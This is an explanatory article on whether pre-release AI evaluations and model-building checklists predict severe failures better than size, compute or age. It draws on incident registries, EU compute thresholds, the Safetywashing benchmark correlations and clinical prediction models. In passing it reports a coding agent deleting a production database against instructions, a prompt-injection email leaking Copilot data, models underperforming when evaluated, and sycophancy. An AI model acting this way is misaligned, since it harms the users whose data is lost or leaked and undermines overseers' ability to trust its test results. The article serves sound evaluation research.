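# Which pre-release checks predict severe failures of AI systems better than size or age

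## Severe failures, indicators and what it means to predict better

Pre-release evaluation means judging how an AI system will behave in use, and how badly it may fail, before the public relies on it. Developers of large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) test each new model on thousands of questions and simulated tasks. Manufacturers of medical AI test their software on patients' scans and records. Reviewers of clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of illness or death, use checklists to assess how developers built them. All of this takes time and money. A far cheaper way to guess which systems are dangerous is to look up their size or release date. As forecasts, the more expensive checks are worth doing only if they identify serious failures better than size or age does.

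A severe failure is an error or action by an AI system that causes, or could readily have caused, serious harm to people, property or institutions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes a clear example. In July 2025 a coding agent (a language model that can run commands as well as write text) on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database, during a freeze on changes and against repeated instructions. The paper also includes a June 2025 demonstration by researchers that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything malicious. It classifies this as a demonstrated weakness rather than a realised harm, because nobody documented harm to a customer. Whether this was a severe failure is less clear, because that depends on how easily an attacker could have done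 the same.

The words "could readily have caused" bring near misses into the definition. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. If AI failures follow a similar pattern, a definition limited to failures that caused major harm would leave researchers with almost nothing to count.

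A pre-deployment indicator is anything measured about a system before release and used to forecast how it will fail afterwards, such as a benchmark score or a reviewer's verdict on how the developers handled missing data. A simple proxy is a crude fact about the system that needs no testing. The usual proxies are parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model), training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP), release date, and type of developer.

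Indicators are easy to confuse with safeguards. Suppose a firm is about to release a coding agent. The share of trial runs in which the agent deletes files despite an instruction not to is an indicator. A prompt that makes a human confirm every deletion is a safeguard, because it changes what happens. Counting deletions in the logs once customers have the agent is monitoring. The counts come too late for the release decision, but the firm can use them to check how well the indicator predicted failures. The confirmation prompt could also serve as an indicator, because the firm knows before release whether it exists.

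### Outcomes that stand in for severe harm

To test an indicator, researchers need an outcome they can count later and compare with it. Severe harm is rare and often hard to trace to one system, so most studies count something else.

| Outcome | What researchers count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Failures that someone noticed and reported | Unreported failures; how much people used the system |
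| Product recalls | Products that a manufacturer withdraws or corrects | Harm that led to no recall |
| Loss of accuracy at external validation | The drop when a model meets people or data other than those its developers used | Whether anyone acted on the wrong predictions, and what followed |
| Misbehaviour rate in use | The share of real conversations or tasks in which a system breaks a stated rule | How serious each breach was; kinds of failure that nobody listed |
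| Score on another test | Agreement between two tests | Whatever neither test covers |

A second test is the weakest of these substitutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and that models sometimes do worse under evaluation than elsewhere. Two tests that miss the same failures can still agree with each other. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for inferring behaviour in use from test results: enough test items to tell a signal from noise, inputs that resemble those real users will send, and grounds for thinking that a pass reflects a general property of the system rather than familiarity with the test items. A high correlation between two tests may satisfy the first requirement without establishing the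 other two.

Misbehaviour rates reflect actual use more closely. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses them to make forecasts that can be tested. Developers can state before release how often they expect a model to misbehave, then compare that figure with what users encounter. However, common and mostly minor lapses dominate any such rate, so it could fall while the risk of a rare disaster rose.

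### A worked example

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 AI systems go on to fail severely. The base rate, the share of all systems that fail severely, is 5%. One regulator knows only the size of each system and flags the 500 largest. Another runs a test and flags the systems that fail it.

| | The 500 largest | The test |
|---|---|---|
| Systems flagged | 500 | 230 |
| Severe failures among them | 40 | 40 |
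| Sound systems among them | 460 | 190 |
| Share of flagged systems that fail | 8% | 17% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 52% | 80% |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Sensitivity is the share of failing systems that a check flags. It is the same for both regulators, who each flag 40 of the 50 failing systems. Specificity is the share of sound systems that a check passes. The size rule passes 490 of the 950 sound systems and the test passes 760, so the test's only advantage is its higher specificity.

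The AUC combines an indicator's sensitivity and specificity into one number. It is the probability that the indicator ranks a randomly chosen failing system as more dangerous than a randomly chosen sound one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. For a yes-or-no flag, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Cook (2018) points out in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* that, for medical tests, the AUC depends only on rank order. It therefore does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted and observed rates.

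If the same test is applied to 1,000 systems of which only 10 fail, its sensitivity and specificity stay at 80% and its AUC does not change. But it now flags 206 systems, of which only 8, or about 4%, fail. A regulator who still quoted 17% would overstate a flagged system's risk of failure more than fourfold.

Whether the difference between 8% and 17% changes what to do depends on how much worse a missed severe failure is than a needless delay. Cook gives the lowest risk at which it makes sense to act as 1/(1 + *t*), where *t* is the harm from missing a real case divided by the harm from a false alarm. By this formula, holding back every system that the size rule flags is worthwhile only if one missed severe failure does more harm than 11.5 needless delays. For the test, the figure is 4.75. Someone who thinks a severe failure is a thousand times worse than a delay would act on either flag,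 and would worry more about the 10 failures that each rule misses.

### Whether the test adds anything to size

These figures don't yet show that the test helps someone who already knows how large each system is. The 8% came from a size rule that flagged half of all systems, but the cutoff could be set elsewhere. Perhaps all 40 failures among the 500 largest systems occurred in the 230 largest, and the test flags exactly those 230 because large models behave in some way that triggers it. Every figure in the right-hand column would be the same, yet a regulator with a list of parameter counts could flag the same systems without running the test.

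Suppose instead that the test has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity at every size. Among the 500 larger systems, it flags 124, of which 32 fail (26%), and passes 376, of which 8 fail (2%). Among the 500 smaller ones, it flags 106, of which 8 fail (8%), and passes 394, of which 2 fail (0.5%). The totals are again 230 flagged and 40 caught, but this time adding the test to the large-or-small split raises the AUC from 0.66 to 0.85. That gain is the test's incremental value, which is how much an indicator improves a forecast once the simple proxies are known.

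The evidence should therefore come from comparing systems of nearly equal size. Splitting systems into large and small is too crude to expose the test that merely tracks size. Within the larger half, that test would still seem to predict failures very well, with 40 failures among the 230 systems it flags and none among the 270 it passes. Researchers can avoid this problem by matching systems closely on size or by including size in a statistical model as a continuous variable.

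Medical statisticians worked through the same problem when laboratories began to offer new blood markers for heart disease. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* writes *r*(*X*) for a prediction from the established markers *X*, and *X*\* for the new marker. The right comparison is between *r*(*X*) and *r*(*X*, *X*\*), the prediction from all the markers together. Comparing *r*(*X*) with *r*(*X*\*) shows only whether the established markers or the new one predict better alone.

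A new marker can have a statistically significant link to the outcome and still barely raise the AUC, especially when the old markers already rank people well. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* describes this pattern as a paradox. A small rise is therefore weak evidence that an indicator is useless, and Cook recommends also counting the cases that cross a threshold that matters for decisions and checking whether they move in the right direction. She warns that adding a variable always seems to improve a model on the data used to build it, so a claim of incremental value needs to be tested on fresh data.

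### Systems that never reach users

Suppose developers trust the test and hold back all 230 systems that it flags. They release the other 770, and 10 of those fail. An outsider sees a failure rate of 1.3% but cannot tell what the test contributed. The 40 flagged systems that would have failed were never released, so the record would look the same if all 230 had been sound.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this gap in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss the hearing only if the judge releases them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem arises far beyond criminal justice, particularly where earlier decisions screen people in or out.

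Researchers can check a stricter release test than the one now in force by applying it to systems already in use, but they cannot learn from those systems whether a laxer test would be safe. A lending example shows why. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that was exploring how machine learning could improve and scale up decisions on very small loans, which human loan officers were making at the time. Repayment records showed who was right when the software would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, but there were no such records for loans that officers had refused and the software would have granted.

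Lakkaraju and colleagues made more progress by using differences among judges, since lenient judges release some of the kinds of defendants that strict judges detain. Differences in developers' standards might be used the same way, but there are few developers, and each mostly judges its own products. A developer may also retrain a model after a bad result and release the new version, so the bad score belongs to a system that nobody used.

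### Counting systems and counting questions

The number of failing systems limits how precisely researchers can estimate a test's sensitivity. If they give a benchmark of 10,000 questions to 20 models, they should expect only one severe failure at a base rate of 5%. Adding questions would make each model's score more precise but would not increase the number of failing models. With 1,000 systems and 50 failures, a test that catches 40 of them has a true sensitivity plausibly between 67% and 89% (a standard 95% interval). With 100 systems and 5 failures, a test that catches 4 has an interval of 38% to 96%. Splitting those five failures by size as well would leave very few in each group.

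Even the number of systems can overstate the evidence, because several versions of one model share training data and code and are likely to share weaknesses. Kumar and colleagues had the same problem with their registry of 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. Of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. Treating every record as independent gives an interval of 20–29%, but when Kumar and colleagues grouped records from the same source, it widened to 15–38%. Models from one maker should probably be grouped in a similar way.

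### Why incident counts are not failure rates

Public incident databases look like the natural place to find outcomes. The trouble is that the number of reports is a product of several things:

reported incidents = uses × failures per use × share of failures that someone reports

Only the middle term, the rate, describes how dangerous a system is. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) show that the number of recorded incidents can rise while the rate falls. They studied conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and treated a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They found 2 matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports. They estimated that harmful conversations rose from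 2.4 million to 4 million between those years. But the total number of relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the rate fell from 60% to 33%.

Those estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and their model gives only a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell. The estimates also concern undesirable replies, which are far less severe than deaths. Still, the sixfold rise would have misled anyone who read it as a rise in danger per conversation. The records also differ in scale, since some describe one person and a few cover thousands of conversations.

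Compulsory reporting does not solve the problem either. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) covers 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, 108 of them with no reported injury. Companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guidance on later data, adds that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than a rival because it hears about more of them. For aviation, Wei and Heim (2025), the longer version of their paper, cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach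 the federal reporting systems, but no comparable figure exists for the AI databases.

Gaps of this kind can make a proxy look like a strong predictor. In the registry of Kumar and colleagues, realised harm appears in 54% of records about fully autonomous systems and in 8% of records about assistants. Much of this difference could come from how cases reach the public. Researchers' demonstrations rarely involve a real victim, while accidents usually do, and the mix of the two varies sharply with autonomy. Kumar and colleagues decline to conclude that autonomy predicts harm, because they have neither counts of use nor matched systems to compare.

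Size is open to the same objection. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors, notes that databases drawn from media coverage miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking firms. These firms also tend to have the most users. A researcher who counted incidents could easily conclude that big models from big companies fail most, when the count mainly reflected use and press attention. Parameter count would then appear to predict failures better than a test that tracked real danger.

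## Size and age as predictors of failure

Parameter count, the most familiar measure of an AI model's size, describes the finished model but not the work that went into training it. Training compute measures that work. Where developers do not publish a figure, researchers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

By this rule, a model with 10 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A model with ten times the parameters takes the same compute if it learns from a tenth of the text, so ranking models by parameters can give a different order from ranking them by compute. People also call a model big when they mean that it does well at many kinds of task. This general capability isn't a simple proxy, because measuring it requires testing the model. It matters here because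 regulators use training compute as an easy stand-in for it.

Age is even more ambiguous than size. A language model released this year is usually more capable than one released three years ago, and a statistical model built on ten-year-old hospital records may no longer fit current patients. But when a system has been in public use for years, its users have had time to find its faults. The claim that older systems fail more could therefore be true if age means years since development and false if it means time in use, even for the same product.

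### Training compute as a first filter

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (one large enough to have a significant impact across the EU market) if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models must notify the European Commission, evaluate and secure the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

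*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends this use of compute, mostly on practical grounds. Anyone with the hardware records can calculate it. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed, so a thousand of them would need about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Developers plan large training runs carefully and can estimate the total before they start, so a regulator can act early. Cloud providers can check the total without seeing the model. Compute is also hard to manipulate, because a developer who cuts it while keeping the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas a developer might change a benchmark score without changing much else. A compute threshold also spares small firms, since Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million in 2024, counting only the chips for the final training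 run.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute tracks danger through three correlations. More compute lowers a model's loss, which is its error in predicting training data. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability brings more risk. They accept that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute a very crude proxy. If each correlation were 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

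The last step also combines two different quantities, the total harm a model might do and how often it fails per use. Capable models can do more damage in the wrong hands, and people use them more widely and rely on them for more important work. But they also make fewer mistakes and may resist manipulation better. Heim and Koessler say in a footnote that nobody has the data to tell which of these trends outweighs the other. Since total failures depend on use as well as on the failure rate, compute could predict total harm fairly well but failures per use poorly, and models trained with more compute might even fail less often per use.

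Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models need a closer look. Capability tests and risk assessments would then determine what precautions a developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead, because it is further removed from risk than capability is.

The EU AI Act's reporting rules could add to the bias that already makes large models look worse in incident counts. Among providers of general-purpose models, only those whose models are classed as posing systemic risk must report serious incidents, and that classification depends largely on training compute.

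### Hooker's objections

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. She cites small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. Hooker attributes much of the improvement in small models to cleaner training data and better training methods.

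These comparisons use parameter counts, though, and a small model trained on far more text is closer to its larger competitor in compute. They also measure capability, not failures in use. (One of Hooker's other examples, Command R, came from Cohere, whose research arm she led.) Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* accepts that smaller models sometimes win but argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. Both claims can be true, because a new small model can beat an old large one and still be far behind the newest large one. The largest training runs are therefore a sensible place to look for the first appearance of a dangerous ability, but as the ability spreads to smaller models, a fixed threshold will miss more of them each year.

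Another objection is that much of a model's capability comes from outside the main training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several routes: letting a model compute for longer on each answer, training a small model to imitate a large one, and fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower set of examples and typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Heim and Koessler accept that improvements after the main run can help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. They would still leave these improvements out of the compute count, because the known relationship between compute and performance concerns the main run and because re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be impractical. A recital to the AI Act suggests including them.

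For forecasting failures, this objection seems to me the strongest of Hooker's, and the AI Act only partly answers it.

Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that a small model trained to imitate a large one could be nearly as capable while staying under 10²⁵ FLOP, but that the Act also allows classification by other indicators and benchmarks. These cover capability but not the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. That training takes so little compute that it barely changes the total, so two models could have equal compute and very different failure rates.

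Later evidence supports Hooker's objection to fixed thresholds. She expected the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to affect only a handful of models, but *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above it by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Once every leading developer's new models exceed the threshold, it can no longer help a regulator choose among them.

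Hooker would set the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year instead of a fixed number, and would use an index of several measures instead of compute alone. A percentile would keep the workload steady, but it would flag the same share of models in a year of harmless releases as in a year of dangerous ones. The index would need test results, so it would no longer be a simple proxy. Heim and Koessler also expect thresholds to move. They could fall as better methods make smaller training runs more capable, or rise if models above the threshold turn out to pose little risk.

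Hooker cites research in which larger models produced more toxic text and memorised more of the rare details in their training data. Such memorisation can leak private information. But these effects appear in models trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and she finds no published justification for setting the threshold there.

### How much safety scores depend on capability

Safety tests would add little information if training compute already determined how a model would score on them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely compute predicts those scores. The title is the paper's term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

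They began with 12 benchmarks of general capability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and ran 26 chat models on all of them. The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ren and colleagues rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would dominate because of its units. They then found the first principal component, which is the set of weights that makes the models' weighted totals vary as much as possible. Each model's capability score is its weighted total:

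capability score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

Here *B* is the rescaled table and PC₁ is the list of weights. If there were only two benchmarks and they rose together, each weight would be 1/√2, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 2/√2, or about 1.4. In the real data, this single score captured 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. Llama-3 8B scored higher than the larger Falcon 40B, at 1.10 to 0.54, which fits what Hooker would expect.

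Finally, Ren and colleagues ran the same models on safety benchmarks, reversed scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation with the capability score. This correlation compares only the order of the models, and ranges from 1 if the two orders match to −1 if one reverses the other. They did the same with training compute for the 21 chat models for which they could estimate it. The table gives the preprint's results for chat models.

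| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Gives replies that suit human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Copes with typos and reworded text | AdvGLUE | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Treats groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | 0.34 |
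| Avoids stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Does not echo the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP Cyber | −0.86 | −0.86 |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP Bio | −0.88 | −0.91 |

(A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.)

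The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA track capability more closely than one capability benchmark typically tracks another. A regulator who knows models' training compute can already account for roughly two-thirds of the variation in how they rank on either test, and some of the rest is noise.

The formula used to score calibration can determine whether the score measures anything beyond accuracy. Two common measures are the Brier score and calibration error. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. For yes-or-no answers at a single level of confidence *c*, of which a share *p* are right, it equals (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term measures calibration error, and the second shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. A model that states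 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, while a perfectly calibrated model that states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Among chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a general-knowledge test, compared with 0.20 for calibration error alone.

A weak correlation does not prove that a test is useful, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, since a test that measured nothing would also correlate weakly. The weak correlations are also imprecise. With 26 models, a standard approximation gives a range of about −0.6 to 0.1 around the −0.31 for jailbreaks, and this approximation treats the models as independent even though some are related.

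On these tests, larger models were better at avoiding misconceptions but more easily swayed by a user's opinion, so no single rule about size would work for both kinds of failure. The strongest negative correlations come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. It measures what a model could help someone do, not how often it would help.

Training a base model to act as an assistant can also reverse the correlation between capability and safety scores. In the conference version of Ren and colleagues' paper, which covers 24 base models and 22 chat models, the correlation between capability and refusal to help with cyberattacks was −0.25 among base models and 0.55 among chat models. On another cybersecurity benchmark, labelled Instruct, the correlation went from −0.43 to −0.90, so the more capable chat models did markedly worse. Scores on tests for made-up facts rose with capability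 in both groups, though the correlation was weaker among chat models (0.53 against 0.70 on HaluEval, the broadest of these tests). Turning a base model into a chat model adds little to its training compute, but can reverse the relationship between compute and safety scores.

The correlation between power-seeking and capability is −0.46 in the paper's preprint and 0.46 in the conference version. Both figures use the power-seeking score from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that tests whether models seek power and break ethical rules. The correlation for BBQ Ambiguous, a bias test, also changes sign. The matching size of the MACHIAVELLI figures suggests that the two versions score power-seeking in opposite directions, but until someone settles which is right, neither is good evidence about power-seeking and scale.

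Capability follows compute very closely, with a correlation of 0.96 among base models in the preprint. But the chat models plotted in the conference version span a thousandfold range of compute, from roughly 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP, and a range that wide makes any real trend stand out. The sample stops about where the EU's presumption begins. Size probably predicts rank less well among models above that threshold, because they are much closer together in compute. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and correlations can shift as models improve. TruthfulQA scores, for example, seemed to track scale less closely among weaker models. The most important limitation is that every outcome is a score on another test. Ren and colleagues show which tests mostly repeat what compute already predicts, but not which of the others predict harm.

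### Release date, ageing and time in use

Release date is hard to separate from size. Heim and Koessler report that the compute behind notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so sorting models by date also roughly sorts them by size. But date adds some information beyond size. In Hooker's leaderboard data, the best models under 13 billion parameters improved quickly over two years, which a rule based on size would miss. A study of whether a safety check adds predictive value should therefore control for both size and date. It still could not show why date mattered, because newer models differ from older ones in their data, their safety training and the tasks people give them.

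Time since development has a more definite effect. A predictive model learns relationships from past data, and its errors grow if those relationships change. Vela and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models*, using four standard types of machine-learning model and 32 datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. They trained models at different points in the period each dataset covered and measured their errors at later dates. Quality declined over time in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. Some models declined gradually, while others held steady for a long time and then failed abruptly. Different types of model could also age differently on the same data.

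Because of that variety, a hospital can use a model's age to decide that an old model needs checking, but not to determine whether it has already failed. The outcome measured was also prediction error, and the models were not language models. A language model can go out of date in a similar way, for example when it writes code for a software library that has changed since its training. But these results don't show that the same share of language models would decline, or that their errors would be severe.

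Systems that have been in use longer tend to have fewer severe failures, but a new system has no time in use. The nearest substitute is its predecessor's record, such as the previous version's failure rate. For older systems, a long record without disasters is reassuring partly because developers fix the faults that users find, but failure rates would fall with age even if they fixed nothing. Suppose 100 systems enter service, of which 80 never fail severely and 20 have a 50% chance each year of failing severely and being withdrawn. On average, 10 of the 100 fail in the first year, then 5 of the remaining 90, then 2.5 of the remaining 85. The failure rate falls from 10% to 5.6% to 2.9% because unsafe systems are withdrawn, although no system has become safer. A buyer choosing among the survivors would be right to prefer an old one, but a developer who took the falling rate as proof that its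 systems mature with use, and tested the next one less, would still face a 10% chance of severe failure in that system's first year.

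## Short checklists of how a model was built

Two models of the same size and age can differ greatly in how carefully their developers built them. In medicine, reviewers judge this from the developers' paper about the model. One checklist they can use is PROBAST (the Prediction model Risk Of Bias Assessment Tool), published in 2019 for clinical prediction models. Most of these models are regression formulas that add up a handful of weighted measurements, so they are far simpler than language models. But researchers have tested hundreds of them on new patients, so they can check whether reviewers' ratings of how a model was built predict how well it later works.

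PROBAST has 20 questions about the patients studied, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. "Yes" always means the developers did something properly. One "no" is enough to rate the model at high risk of bias, meaning flaws in its development probably inflated its reported accuracy. If the only fault a reviewer finds is that the paper omits information they need, they rate the risk as "unclear".

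### Six questions out of twenty

The full checklist takes up to an hour per model and requires knowledge of both the disease and the statistics. Venema, Wessler and colleagues therefore made a short form in *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)* (2021). Methodologists judged how much each flaw was likely to hurt a model's performance on new patients, and kept six questions that a trained research assistant could answer in about 15 minutes. The team then used the short form to assess 556 models.

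| Question | Flaw that earns a point | Why it should matter on new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Developers defined or measured the outcome differently for different patients | The model partly learns who did the measuring |
| Events per variable | Too few patients had the outcome for the number of predictors | Chance patterns look like real ones |
| Continuous predictors | Developers split a measurement such as age into two groups | With a cutoff at 65, patients aged 66 and 90 look the same to the model, while those aged 64 and 66 look different |
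| Missing data | Developers handled incomplete records badly, for example by dropping those patients | The remaining patients may be healthier or sicker than the ones the model will meet |
| Univariable analysis | Developers chose predictors by testing each one alone | They miss predictors that matter only alongside others, and keep some that passed by luck |
| Correction for overfitting | Developers measured accuracy on the patients they built the model from, without adjusting for this | The published accuracy is too high |

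Events per variable is the number of patients who had the outcome divided by the number of predictors. Even a study of 2,000 patients has a ratio of only 2 if 60 of them died and the developers tried 30 predictors. If none of the 30 had any real connection with death, a standard significance test at the 5% level would still pick out 1.5 of them on average. *Prediction models for adverse events from prostate cancer curative radiotherapy*, a review that uses the short form, applies a threshold for missing data of 5% of patients. Above that, developers should use multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values and combines the results.

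Each flaw adds a point, so scores run from 0 to 6, and a single point puts a model at high risk. Venema and colleagues made one exception. In a very large dataset, luck has little influence, so they gave no points for univariable analysis or a missing correction if there were at least 25 events per candidate predictor. (If the number of candidates was unknown, they required 50 events per predictor in the final model.)

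Reviewers compared the two forms on 102 cardiovascular models, 52 of them about stroke. Full PROBAST rated 98 as high risk and 4 as low risk. The short form flagged 96 of the 98 and none of the 4, a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 100%. These figures measure agreement with the longer checklist, not whether the models later failed. The perfect specificity was close to inevitable, because the short form's six questions come from PROBAST and a model that fails one of them should fail the full checklist too.

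### Accuracy lost on new patients

Venema and colleagues then turned to a registry of 1,382 cardiovascular models published between 1990 and March 2015. Researchers had tested 556 of them on people other than those the developers used. The outcome was the change in discrimination (how well a model ranks patients by risk), which Venema and colleagues measured with the AUC:

change in discrimination = [(validation AUC − 0.5) − (development AUC − 0.5)] / (development AUC − 0.5) × 100%

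Subtracting 0.5 removes the AUC that guessing would achieve. A model whose AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 loses half of its 0.20 advantage over guessing, so the change is −50%. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 is a change of only −25%. Weak models can produce extreme figures, such as −180% for a fall from 0.55 to 0.46.

The published AUC and the AUC on new patients were both available for 1,147 validations. The median change was −0.9% for low-risk models and −11.7% for high-risk ones. For a model with a published AUC of 0.80, these changes would give AUCs of 0.797 and 0.765 on new patients. The gap narrowed but remained when Venema and colleagues looked only at validations on patients very similar to the original ones, where the medians were −1.4% and −8.8%.

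The groups differed more in their large losses than in their medians. A quarter of the validations of high-risk models showed a loss of more than a third, while the largest loss for any low-risk model was 20%. Among high-risk models, those with fewer points tended to lose less.

### The checklist against size and age

Low-risk models might have done better only because they were newer or their developers had more data. Venema and colleagues tested this with a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. It included 19 factors, covered 1,048 validations, and accounted for repeated validations of the same model.

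| Factor | Difference in the change in discrimination | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low instead of high risk of bias | 16.8 points better | 6.1 to 27.6 |
| Validation at one centre instead of several | 9.4 points better | 4.2 to 14.7 |
| Patients closely related to the original ones instead of distantly | 8.3 points better | 2.2 to 14.4 |
| Each year between development and validation | 1.2 points worse | 0.5 to 1.8 |
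| Sample size; number of parameters | Not among the significant factors that the paper lists | |

The gap between low and high risk was 14.7 points before adjustment for the other factors and 16.8 points after it, so the checklist was not simply picking out newer models or ones built on more data. The adjusted gap is modest in practice. Venema and colleagues translate it into an AUC difference of 0.02 for a model with a published AUC of 0.60, and 0.07 for one with a published AUC of 0.90.

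Sample size and the number of parameters are the closest equivalents here to a language model's amount of training text and parameter count. They may still have an effect even though the result was not significant. Sample size, the number of events and events per variable tend to rise together, so a regression that includes all three cannot easily separate their effects. The checklist also partly accounts for size, because one of its six questions is about events per variable.

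Dividing 16.8 by 1.2 gives 14, so a low-risk model tested 14 years after its development would lose about as much discrimination as a high-risk model tested immediately. This figure is very rough, since combining the extreme ends of the two intervals gives anything from 3 to 55 years. The estimate also depends on models losing the same amount each year, and some of the models that Vela and colleagues studied did not. Unlike age, the checklist can also help a regulator choose among new models.

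The comparison also overstates the checklist's importance because it sets a yes-or-no verdict against a single year of age. Models differ in age by many years, and very few pass the checklist. Only 26 of the 1,048 validations in the regression concerned models rated low-risk. One way to allow for this is to multiply each effect by the standard deviation of its factor across the sample. For the checklist, this gives 16.8 × √(0.025 × 0.975), or about 2.6 points. Age would match that if the number of years between development and validation had a standard deviation of just 2.2, and it was probably larger, since the models span 25 years. The checklist verdict therefore matters more than a few years of age for the rare model that passes, but age probably explains more of the variation in lost accuracy across all the models.

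### A flag on almost every model

On the short form, 527 of the 556 models (95%) rated as high risk, 20 as low risk and 9 as unclear risk, so a regulator who held back every flagged model would approve almost none of them.

The published quartiles allow a rough estimate of how well the flag picks out large losses. The model lost more than a third of its discrimination in a quarter (about 278) of the 1,113 usable validations of high-risk models, and in none of the 28 usable validations of low-risk models. If such a loss counts as failure, the flag has a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of only 3%, because it passes just 28 of the 863 validations without one. The AUC is about 0.52, barely better than guessing. The full score from 0 to 6 would probably do better, since models with fewer points lost less. Venema and colleagues suggest that an intermediate category might be worth exploring.

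Models of liver failure have the same problem as models of heart disease. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with acute on chronic liver failure* reports 1,417 PROBAST assessments, mostly of attempts to validate existing models, and only 7 gave a rating of low risk of bias.

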